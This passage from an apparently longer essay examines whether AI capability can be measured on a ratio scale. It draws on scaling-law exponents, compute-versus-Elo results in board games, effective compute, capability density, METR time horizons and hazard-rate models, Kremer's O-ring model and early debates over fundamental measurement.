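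| Exponent α | Cut in reducible loss from doubling compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.093 | 6.2% | 1,700 times |
| 0.106 | 7.1% | 690 times |
| 0.154 | 10.1% | 90 times |

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that pace, halving the reducible loss takes about three years with the largest exponent in the table and ten with the smallest.

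The exponent depends partly on the treatment of E, the irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits loss against model size for six Pythia models, and leaving out E changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. E also affects what "half the loss" means. Suppose two models have losses of 2.9 and 2.4. If E is 1.9, their reducible losses are 1.0 and 0.5, so the second is half the first. If E is 1.7, they are 1.2 and 0.7, and the second is 58% of the first. As with temperatures in Celsius, the ratio depends on where the zero is set, but here the zero is an estimate with its own error.

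Even if E were known exactly, there would be more than one way to convert loss into capability, and the scaling law gives no reason to prefer one over another. For example, capability could be defined as one divided by the reducible loss, or as one divided by the square of the reducible loss. Both definitions rank every model in the same order, but with α = 0.093, doubling capability takes 1,700 times the compute under the first and only 42 times under the second.

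### Games in which the odds follow compute

The best case for a ratio scale comes from board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents learned by playing against themselves, using a method called AlphaZero. Over a wide range of compute, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points on the Elo rating system used in chess, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three.

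Two wins in three are odds of 2 to 1, so the odds seemed to equal the ratio of the two budgets. Jones offered a toy model of why this might be. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Players in the toy model can also pool their draws. A team's strength is then the sum of its members' strengths, which is enough to make pooling a concatenation operation. Real Hex agents can't pool their training like this, so the toy model matches them only in the odds of winning.

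Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, put the result in a more general form. The odds that agent i beats agent j are

(Cᵢ / Cⱼ)^α,

where the C's are the agents' training budgets and this α is a different exponent from the one for loss. Only α = 1 makes the odds equal the ratio of compute. When Neumann and Gros reworked Jones's ratings they got about 1.3, so two in three was a slight understatement. They also trained their own AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. Both games gave 0.55.

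| Game | α | Wins with twice the compute | Wins with ten times the compute | Compute needed for 2-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 71% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| Toy model | 1 | 67% | 91% | 2 times |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 3.5 times |

This is still impressive for a single game, because the exponent stays the same over a wide range of budgets. A given ratio of compute therefore always gives the same odds of winning, and anyone can check a claim about two agents by having them play each other. But doubling the compute gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 in one game and 1.5 to 1 in another. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs, and suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks might explain it.

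The law also holds only over a middle range of compute. Jones found that ratings were flat while agents still played at random and flat again once they played perfectly. Connect Four has a known perfect strategy, so Neumann and Gros could check the upper end of the range directly, and their trend broke off when agents came within about ten Elo points of a perfect player. Beyond that point extra compute adds nothing, so positivity fails. The Archimedean condition also fails, because no amount of compute produces an agent that beats perfect play.

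In some games the trend ends earlier. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that in checkers and the African game oware, agents improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play wasn't the limit. Games of checkers and oware converge on a fairly small set of endings, which makes late positions unusually common in the training data. The larger networks got better at those positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more.

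### Odds of a right answer

Language models mostly face questions rather than opponents, so the nearest equivalent is the odds of a right answer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, supply the pieces. They gave each model a single capability number, from which Epoch AI later built its Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that a benchmark score is a logistic function of capability minus difficulty, multiplied by a slope for that benchmark. Within three families of Llama models, they fitted capability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute:

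capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

Combining the two gives a law of the same form as the one for board games. The odds of success are proportional to compute raised to the power k × slope. Their average k was 0.168. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense whose slope they set to 1, doubling the training compute would raise a score of 50% to about 53%. On a benchmark with a slope of 6, it would raise 50% to 67%, and the odds would again match the ratio of compute.

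This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the games. The logistic curve is an assumption, each Llama family has only four models, and k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across families. The exponent also changes with the benchmark's slope, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Making the tasks more similar in difficulty could therefore change how much a doubling of compute appears to help.

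### Compute spent on answering

A model also uses compute each time it answers. *Reasoning models* write out long chains of intermediate steps before they respond, and each token takes about the same number of operations, so this compute is additive too. Repeated sampling is another way to use it. On reasoning benchmarks, a hundredfold increase in answering compute fairly often raises a score from 20% to 80%. That multiplies the odds by 16, which would be an exponent of 0.6, close to the figure for Connect Four. For some combinations of model and benchmark, the curve is flatter or levels off below 80%.

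The same increase in training compute doesn't always produce the same improvement. For OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, the trend for extra reinforcement learning was half as steep as the trend for longer answers, so raising its score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times the compute. The odds of a correct answer grow with compute to the power of 0.3 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 for longer answers.

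Adding the operations used in training and answering does not give a measure of capability, although more of either improves results. Jones measured how well one substitutes for the other in Hex, where ten times the training compute made up for about fifteen times less compute during play. Two agents can therefore be equally strong even if one used much more compute in training and the other uses much more on each move. Which of them has used more in total depends on how many games they have played. The sum correctly counts the compute used, but it grows with every game while the agents' strength stays the same.

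McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones and found that how a system uses its answering compute also matters.

### Effective compute

Raw compute can't be used to rank models from different years, because newer methods achieve more with the same compute. Forecasters correct for this with *effective compute*, the amount of computation a reference method would need to reach the same score. If a model built with a new method needs 10²² operations to reach a score that would take the reference method 10²³, its effective compute is 10²³ operations. The ratio of effective to raw compute, here 10, is the *compute-equivalent gain*.

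Effective compute gives capability a unit and a zero, both borrowed from an input, and ratios then look as solid as ratios of length. Whether they are depends on the reference method. Suppose two methods have the same irreducible loss E and the same exponent α, and differ only in the constant A. Setting their losses equal shows that the first needs

(A₁/A₂)^(1/α)

times as much compute as the second, whatever the loss. A ratio between two models is then the same in either method's compute, just as a ratio of lengths is the same in metres and feet.

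If the exponents differ, the amounts of compute that the two methods need for the same loss satisfy

C₁ = constant × C₂^(α₂/α₁).

The two scales still rank models in the same order but give different ratios between them, just as the scales for joining rods end to end and at right angles did.

Compute can serve as a borrowed unit for capability only if scaling exponents are the same across model families. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that they are, and that only the coefficients vary. It also discusses a rival view, in which the exponent depends on the statistics of the training text and the design of the network, so a new design could change it.

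Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced. They trained both at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters, and subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, so the Transformers' advantage grew with scale.

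Because those two numbers differ, the compute ratio between two models depends on which network is used to measure it. With the exponent of 0.093, a Transformer at the lower loss needs about 27 times the compute of one at the higher loss. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need to reach the same losses, the ratio is 27 × 29/7.9, or about 100.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers using *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but 0% a year relative to ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

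The same dependence may explain a large gap between estimates. An earlier analysis found that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements at small scale and allowed for others from the literature, which together gave a factor of less than 100. When they extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the factor was 3,360, mostly from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text. The extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude, and LSTMs might have done better if people had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on Transformers. But the growth from 7.9 to 29 is already large, and it lies within the range they fitted.

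Other gains shrink with scale. An *optimiser* is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimisers with the standard one, AdamW. The fastest were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient for models with 1.2 billion. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that larger networks may already provide some of the benefit of these optimisers.

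The unit also depends on how well the reference method was tuned. Wen and colleagues took a widely used AdamW recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changed only the learning rate, and made training up to twice as fast. Any method that had looked twice as efficient as the old recipe would look no better than the retuned one.

The gains from separate improvements also do not simply multiply. If each improvement multiplied efficiency by a fixed amount, the logarithms of the gains would add, as the lengths of rods do when they are joined end to end. Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes one at a time, and the product of the gains was 21.7, but all the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9.

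*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two formulas for how algorithms and compute work together. The conventional one makes capability A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms (a different A from the constant in the scaling law) and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is

min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With T = 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 multiplies capability by 100 under the first formula and leaves it unchanged under the second. The paper adds that progress may have favoured large scales because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that would work there. If that is right, the pattern could change when budgets stop growing, but past gains would still have no single size.

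Epoch AI's best-known estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, relies on the simpler assumption. Ho and colleagues took the part of each year's improvement that compute didn't explain and converted it into compute using the slope k. The conversion is exponential, so small differences in k change the estimate greatly.

| Llama family used for k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | Likely range |
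|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Getting that rise from compute alone would take about 16 times as much compute with Llama 2's k and 98 times as much with Llama 3.1's. Ho and colleagues assumed that an improvement is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale, but said they lacked the data to test this. The evidence from LSTMs concerns loss on text rather than benchmark scores, so it doesn't refute their figure, but it does give reason to question the assumption.

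A reference method can also be unable to match the system being measured. Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimate that no single model of any size could match their ensemble of three small ones, so the ensemble would have no equivalent on a scale of larger single models.

### Capability density

Model size can serve as the borrowed unit instead of compute. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's *capability density* as

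effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 performs like a reference model with 12 billion. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives 3.5 months for the period from February 2023 to April 2025.

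When density doubles, a model needs half as many parameters to reach the same score. It doesn't mean that a model of the same size has become twice as capable, and the densest models aren't the best. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open models at the time, but smaller models had higher densities.

Xiao and colleagues calculate a model's effective parameters in two steps. They first convert its benchmark score into a loss with an S-shaped curve, and then convert the loss into a size with a scaling law. Near the top of the S-curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in loss, which the scaling law magnifies further. They fitted that law to models with 5 million to 800 million parameters, so the effective size of any larger model is an extrapolation.

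The formula also cannot give every model an effective size. It assumes that the reference model trains on one trillion tokens, which fixes the part of its loss that depends only on the amount of text D, b × D^(−β). Adding parameters cannot reduce this part, so a model whose loss is lower than the reference model can reach at any size has no effective size. Newer models can reach such a loss by training on more text. Llama 3, for example, used 15 trillion tokens.

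Training on more text also raises density without saving training compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer who halves the parameters and doubles the tokens uses as much as before. If the score stays the same, the density has doubled. The smaller model does take less compute to run, but part of the rise in density comes from dividing training compute differently between parameters and tokens rather than from better methods.

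The problem of exponents also applies to density. Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers can increase the exponent that links loss to model size by improving data, algorithms and architecture. But if a new recipe has a larger exponent than the reference recipe, its density grows with model size, so no single density value describes the recipe.

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. They used five benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Obscure facts are harder to compress into fewer parameters. On a test of such facts, open models of a given size appear not to have improved over time, which would mean that capability density measured this way isn't doubling.

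## Chaining subtasks into longer tasks

Copies, votes and extra compute all combine systems. Another approach is to keep one system fixed and combine its tasks. Let x ∘ y be the task of doing x and then y, which counts as a success only if both parts succeed. The difficulty of tasks might then add up, but deriving the capability of systems from it takes a further step.

Let p(x) be the system's chance of completing x. If the steps fail independently, p(x ∘ y) = p(x) × p(y), so the quantity

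δ(x) = −ln p(x)

adds: δ(x ∘ y) = δ(x) + δ(y). A task that the system completes 90% of the time has a difficulty of 0.105. Two such tasks in a row succeed 81% of the time, which gives 0.211. (For repeated attempts the additive quantity was −ln(1 − p), because there the chances of failure multiply.)

Chaining meets every condition on the checklist for one fixed system and tasks that it completes sometimes but not always, for the same reasons that repeated attempts at one task do. For example, a long enough chain of easy steps is harder than any single task. A chain of 459 steps, each with a 99% success rate, succeeds less often than one task with a 1% success rate. Solvability requires tasks that the system almost never fails, such as copying out a line of text. "Task y is twice as difficult as x" then means that the system completes y as often as it completes x followed by a new task of equal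 difficulty. The second task has to be new because a system that has just solved x can repeat its answer.

### The half-life model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents, a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Agents tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simple explanation that, for every minute a person would need, the agent runs the same risk of an error that ruins the whole attempt. That risk per unit of task length, given success so far, is the agent's *hazard rate*.

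Let S(t) be the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours. Ord assumes that one can cut a task anywhere without changing this chance, so that an hour-long task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row, or as one of 20 minutes and forty of one minute. Then S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t), and −ln S(t) adds whenever lengths add. A quantity that adds in this way and never falls as t grows must be proportional to t, so

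−ln S(t) = ht, or S(t) = e^(−ht),

where h is the hazard rate. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length ln 2/h, which is its 50% *time horizon*. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so Ord calls this length the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon means halving the hazard rate.

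Ord uses the formula to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also gives the longest task that an agent with a one-hour half-life can do at other success rates.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes |
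| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds |

If B has half of A's hazard rate, B's horizon is twice A's in every row, so the ratio between the two agents' horizons doesn't depend on the required reliability. This independence is attractive, and it fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 212 and 213 days.

The gap between the two horizons is a rougher test. The formula predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR first estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A later estimate, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites, was about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. These ratios fall on either side of the prediction, so one agent's ratio is too noisy to be strong evidence for or against the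 formula.

### How METR measures horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. Each agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits the curve

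S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β),

where T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The horizon measures the tasks rather than the agent's stamina. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons at the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. By early 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the leading agents precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight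 hours or more, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

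The human times are uncertain. METR's contractors lack the background a regular employee has, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would need less time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is what we'd expect, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally cancels out of their ratios. The error wouldn't cancel if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether it had.

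### Hazard rates on different kinds of work

A scale in human hours may depend on the agent, even though a task takes a person the same time whichever agent attempts it later. An agent may be more likely to fail during an hour of one kind of work than during an hour of another. Suppose A's hazard rate is 0.2 per hour for programming and 0.4 for translation, while B's is 0.1 for both. An hour of translation is then as difficult as two hours of programming for A, but only as difficult as one hour for B. B's half-life is twice A's on programming and four times A's on translation.

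A scale of difficulty that holds for every system again requires the factoring condition, here that the ratio between two models' hazard rates is the same on every kind of task:

h(M, j) = g(j) / c(M),

where g(j) depends only on the kind of work j and c(M) only on the model M. If it held, c would be a ratio scale for models, and "B is twice A" would mean that B completes chains twice as long as A does, equally reliably, whatever the work.

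METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The different levels are not a problem, because g(j) accounts for them, but the growth rates must be equal, not just similar, for a single number to relate an old model to a new one. If horizons double every four months in one domain and every five in another, then over two years they grow 64-fold in the first and 28-fold in the second.

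There is also some reason to expect the ratios to differ. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that depends on judgment, and that staff considered none of the results useful. Within a year, though, the best newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". These grades can't be converted into hazard rates, so nobody can yet compare the ratio for this work with the ratio for programming.

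### Falling hazards and mixed tasks

Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if κ = 1, falls as the task goes on if κ < 1, and rises if κ > 1. The estimated κ was below 1 for every model, with most near 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. For agents or people with the same 50% horizon, κ values of 1, 0.6 and 0.37 imply quite different success rates on tasks of other lengths.

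| Task length | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | AI agents (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

With κ = 0.6, a two-hour task is only about 1.5 times as difficult as a one-hour task on the −ln p scale, so difficulty no longer adds as hours do. High reliability is also very hard to predict. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

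But these curves average over many tasks, and averaging can make a constant hazard look like a falling one, much as it turned an exponential fall into a power law for repeated attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of all one-hour tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. If the hazard is constant within each task, the success rates for two-hour tasks are 81% and 1%. They average 41%, rather than the 25% expected if every task had the same constant hazard. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Real tasks of similar length do differ this much. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

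Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a success curve alone can't show how the hazard changes during a task. When β is below 1 in METR's formula, tasks whose hazard falls, stays constant or rises could all produce the same curve, given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks, so more data of the same sort wouldn't distinguish between them.

Running an agent on the same task twice does help. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. In the example above, the chance that both one-hour runs succeed averages 41%, the same as for one two-hour run. If the hazard fell as work went on, the second hour of a long run would be safer than the first hour of a new run, and one two-hour run would be more likely to succeed than two one-hour runs in a row.

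Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model for which the hazard clearly fell. For the leading models, two successes on a one-hour task were typically about as likely as one success on a task of 1.3 or 1.4 hours, depending on the data set, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao also compared only runs from different batches, because runs that METR launched together might share a fault that makes their results match too often, which would produce the same pattern. The hazard still appeared to rise for all five leading models in the older data and for three of five in the newer data. But the apparent rise disappeared for all ten leading models in the newer data when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on.

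A rising hazard is only one possible reading of the falling curve. Tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for agents from the start. The test treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that carries on for longer, but METR's data contain no task at two lengths. Zhao suggests repeated runs on longer and longer portions of the same task, which would separate the two explanations. Until somebody does this, the curve is weak evidence about what happens within any one task, and the constant hazard remains a convenient assumption.

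### Errors that spread and errors that get repaired

One can also study chains whose steps are known in advance. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models both the plan and the knowledge they needed for a long task, so that only the execution could go wrong. They point out that small gains in accuracy per step compound. If a model gets each step right with probability a, independently, it has an even chance of finishing a chain of

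ln 0.5 / ln a

steps. That is 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. A test of single steps would show progress slowing to a crawl while the length of chain kept doubling.

The steps were not independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models showed the effect too. Letting models think before answering reduced it, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that Qwen3's accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed relatively stable in thinking mode.

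Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, does not affect the −ln p scale when a single error ruins the whole chain. A successful chain then contains no earlier errors for the model to imitate, so self-conditioning only makes failed attempts worse. It does matter when a job can still succeed after a mistake, because the mistake raises the risk of error on later steps. The difficulty of the whole job then depends on how its steps interact, and adding up the difficulties of the steps gives the wrong answer.

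Adding up subtasks also fails when an agent can repair its mistakes, because repairs change how long a chain it can finish. An agent that fails 10% of its steps has about an even chance of finishing a chain of six or seven steps. If it later notices and fixes 80% of those failures, only 2% of steps stay wrong, and it has about an even chance of finishing 34. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that models sometimes replace correct answers with wrong ones when they reconsider. If the same agent also spoils 3% of its correct steps while checking, 4.7% of steps end up wrong, and the chain it has an even chance of finishing shrinks to about 14 steps.

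METR's horizons reflect any recovery from mistakes during a run, and Kwa and colleagues cite the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons horizons have grown. A halved hazard rate may therefore come from fewer errors, more repairs, or both. Ord took the good fit of the half-life formula as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes, but the hint is much weaker if hazards don't stay constant.

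Even monotonicity can fail when one part of a job makes a later part easier. Suppose an agent must change a large program, and starts by either writing thorough tests (80% success) or tidying the layout (90% success). The change itself works 95% of the time with the tests in place and 60% without them. The job that starts with the harder part then succeeds 76% of the time and the one that starts with the easier part 54%, a result that no difficulties assigned to the parts separately can produce.

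### Length without difficulty

Human working time adds by definition, at least for a person who doesn't tire, so ten sums that take five seconds each take 50 seconds. But ten easy additions aren't a harder kind of arithmetic than one; they only give more chances to make a mistake. ADeLe, a set of scales published in 2025 for rating what tasks demand, calls this *amalgamation* and scores the amount of work separately, as Volume, so that a long list of trivial questions isn't mistaken for a deep one.

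METR makes a similar distinction. It regards 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide up the problems. It treats searching ten million words of text for particular items the same way. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

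The rule is sensible because scoring the whole batch as a single pass or fail would make routine work look impossibly difficult. An agent that solves 90% of one-hour problems would get about 900 of the 1,000 right, but its chance of getting them all right is around 1 in 10⁴⁶.

But the rule also excludes the simplest way of joining tasks, which is to do unrelated ones back to back. Two such eight-hour tasks don't make a 16-hour task in METR's sense, even though their success rates follow the multiplication rule almost perfectly. The tasks that do qualify have parts that depend on one another, so the parts' success rates may not multiply. METR's scale of task length is additive because human hours are, but whether difficulty for an AI agent follows those hours is an empirical question.

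A task's difficulty for AI doesn't closely follow the time it takes people. Ord mentions spatial puzzles that people solve at a glance and AI systems could not, and rote calculations that take people a long time and computers almost none. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how human time converts into difficulty for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

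The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard rate for all tasks. Under a constant rate, an agent that completes two-minute tasks 90% of the time should complete 30-minute tasks 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). The mismatch may arise partly because METR assembled its suite from separate collections, so short and long tasks differ in kind as well as in length. If so, the half-life formula could still hold within each kind of task, but each kind would have a different hazard rate.

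### The O-ring model

Economists have a version of the same multiplication. In 1993 Michael Kremer published a model of production named after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires n tasks, each done by one worker, and a worker's quality q is the chance of doing the task without ruining the product. Leaving out capital, expected output is

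B × n × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where B is the output per worker when everything goes right. With five workers of quality 0.9, the product survives 59% of the time. Put a worker of quality 0.45 in one of the five places and the figure halves, to 30%.

The firm can't make up the loss by hiring a second worker of quality 0.45, because the position holds only one worker. Several weak workers therefore can't replace a strong one. The firm could open a second production line, but this would increase the number of products while leaving each as likely to fail as before.

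A strong worker's value also depends on the other workers. In a job with two tasks, replacing a worker of quality 0.5 with one of 0.9 raises the success rate by 36 percentage points if the partner's quality is 0.9, but by only 20 points if it is 0.5. Two strong and two weak workers therefore produce more when the strong work together, completing 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 products on average, against 0.90 for two mixed teams. Kremer used this to explain why skilled workers cluster in the same firms and countries. A worker's contribution in products therefore isn't a fixed amount that can be added up across teams.

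Kremer's assumption can fail for AI systems, because a developer can have a model attempt the same step several times if something can check the step. On a job of 20 steps, a strong model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the whole job in 54% of attempts. A weak model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the job 53% of the time if it has a perfect check after every step and up to five tries at each. If the check comes only at the end of the job, the weak model needs about 727,000 attempts at the whole job for an even chance of at least one success.

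## Whether measurement needs a joining operation

Joining AI systems or tasks gives additive scales for attempts at one task, throughput on one kind of work, and compute, but not for capability in general. How much that matters depends on whether measurement has to start from a joining operation. Physicists and psychologists argued about this in the 1930s, when psychologists wanted to measure how loud a sound seems to a listener.

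### The quarrel over sensations

The English physicist Norman Campbell argued in 1920 that direct measurement rests on two laws. The objects must fall into an order, and some physical operation on them must behave like addition. He called attributes that obey both laws, such as length, weight and electrical resistance, *fundamental*. He called attributes that scientists can measure only through fundamental ones *derived*. Density is the standard example. A less dense liquid floats on a denser one, which gives an order, but pouring two liquids together doesn't add their densities, so physicists divide mass by volume.

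Reese (1943) explains in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* that even the first law is strict. Some minerals can't scratch each other yet differ in their ability to scratch a third, so two minerals that can't scratch each other aren't necessarily equally hard. Campbell concluded that hardness defined by scratching wasn't measurable at all. Two AI models would break the law in the same way if they won equally often against each other but at different rates against a third.

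In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee of physicists and psychologists, including Campbell, to consider whether anyone could measure sensations. According to Narens and Luce, a majority declared in 1940 that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible, because nobody could find a suitable operation of addition. One physicist, Guild, wrote that calling psychologists' methods measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse". In the final report, some members admitted that new facts might change their minds.

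Reese objected that the physicists had added a requirement. Campbell's logical conditions concern only how a joined object must behave, but in practice the physicists also wanted the parts to be physically together, like weights on one pan. Being together is neither necessary nor sufficient for addition. Three beans in New York and two in London make five beans, while a rod that hangs beneath another adds nothing to its length. Two electrical coils in series have a combined inductance of L₁ + L₂ + 2M or L₁ + L₂ − 2M, depending on how their magnetic fields interact. Even a plausible way of joining objects can therefore fail to add their quantities, and only experiment can show which ways work.

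The psychologist Stevens, whose loudness scale was part of what the committee disputed, gave a more radical answer in 1946. He argued that what matters about a scale is its admissible transformations, regardless of how the scale was constructed.

Stevens was right that measurement doesn't require addition. But he also had listeners assign numbers to sounds according to how loud they seemed, and held that the results formed a ratio scale. Narens and Luce reply that intuition can't establish this. Showing that a procedure yields a ratio scale requires an explicit model of it, with conditions that the data could violate. Anyone who publishes a capability score has to meet the same requirement.

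### Copying and resetting

The committee's majority had a practical reason for pessimism, because nobody can copy a listener, erase the memory of the first tone before playing the second, or join one person's sensation to another's. Developers, however, can copy a model exactly, return it to the same state before every question, and connect its outputs to those of other models. AI therefore has many candidate joining operations, but they violate different conditions or add up different things.

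The ability to copy and reset models also helps with scales that involve no joining. A person who meets the same question twice may remember the answer, so test theorists have to infer someone's chance of success from the answers that many people give to many questions. An evaluator can run a model 1,000 times on one question and estimate a success rate near 50% to within about three percentage points. AI evaluators can therefore directly check assumptions about success rates that psychologists mostly have to take on trust.

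### Scales without addition

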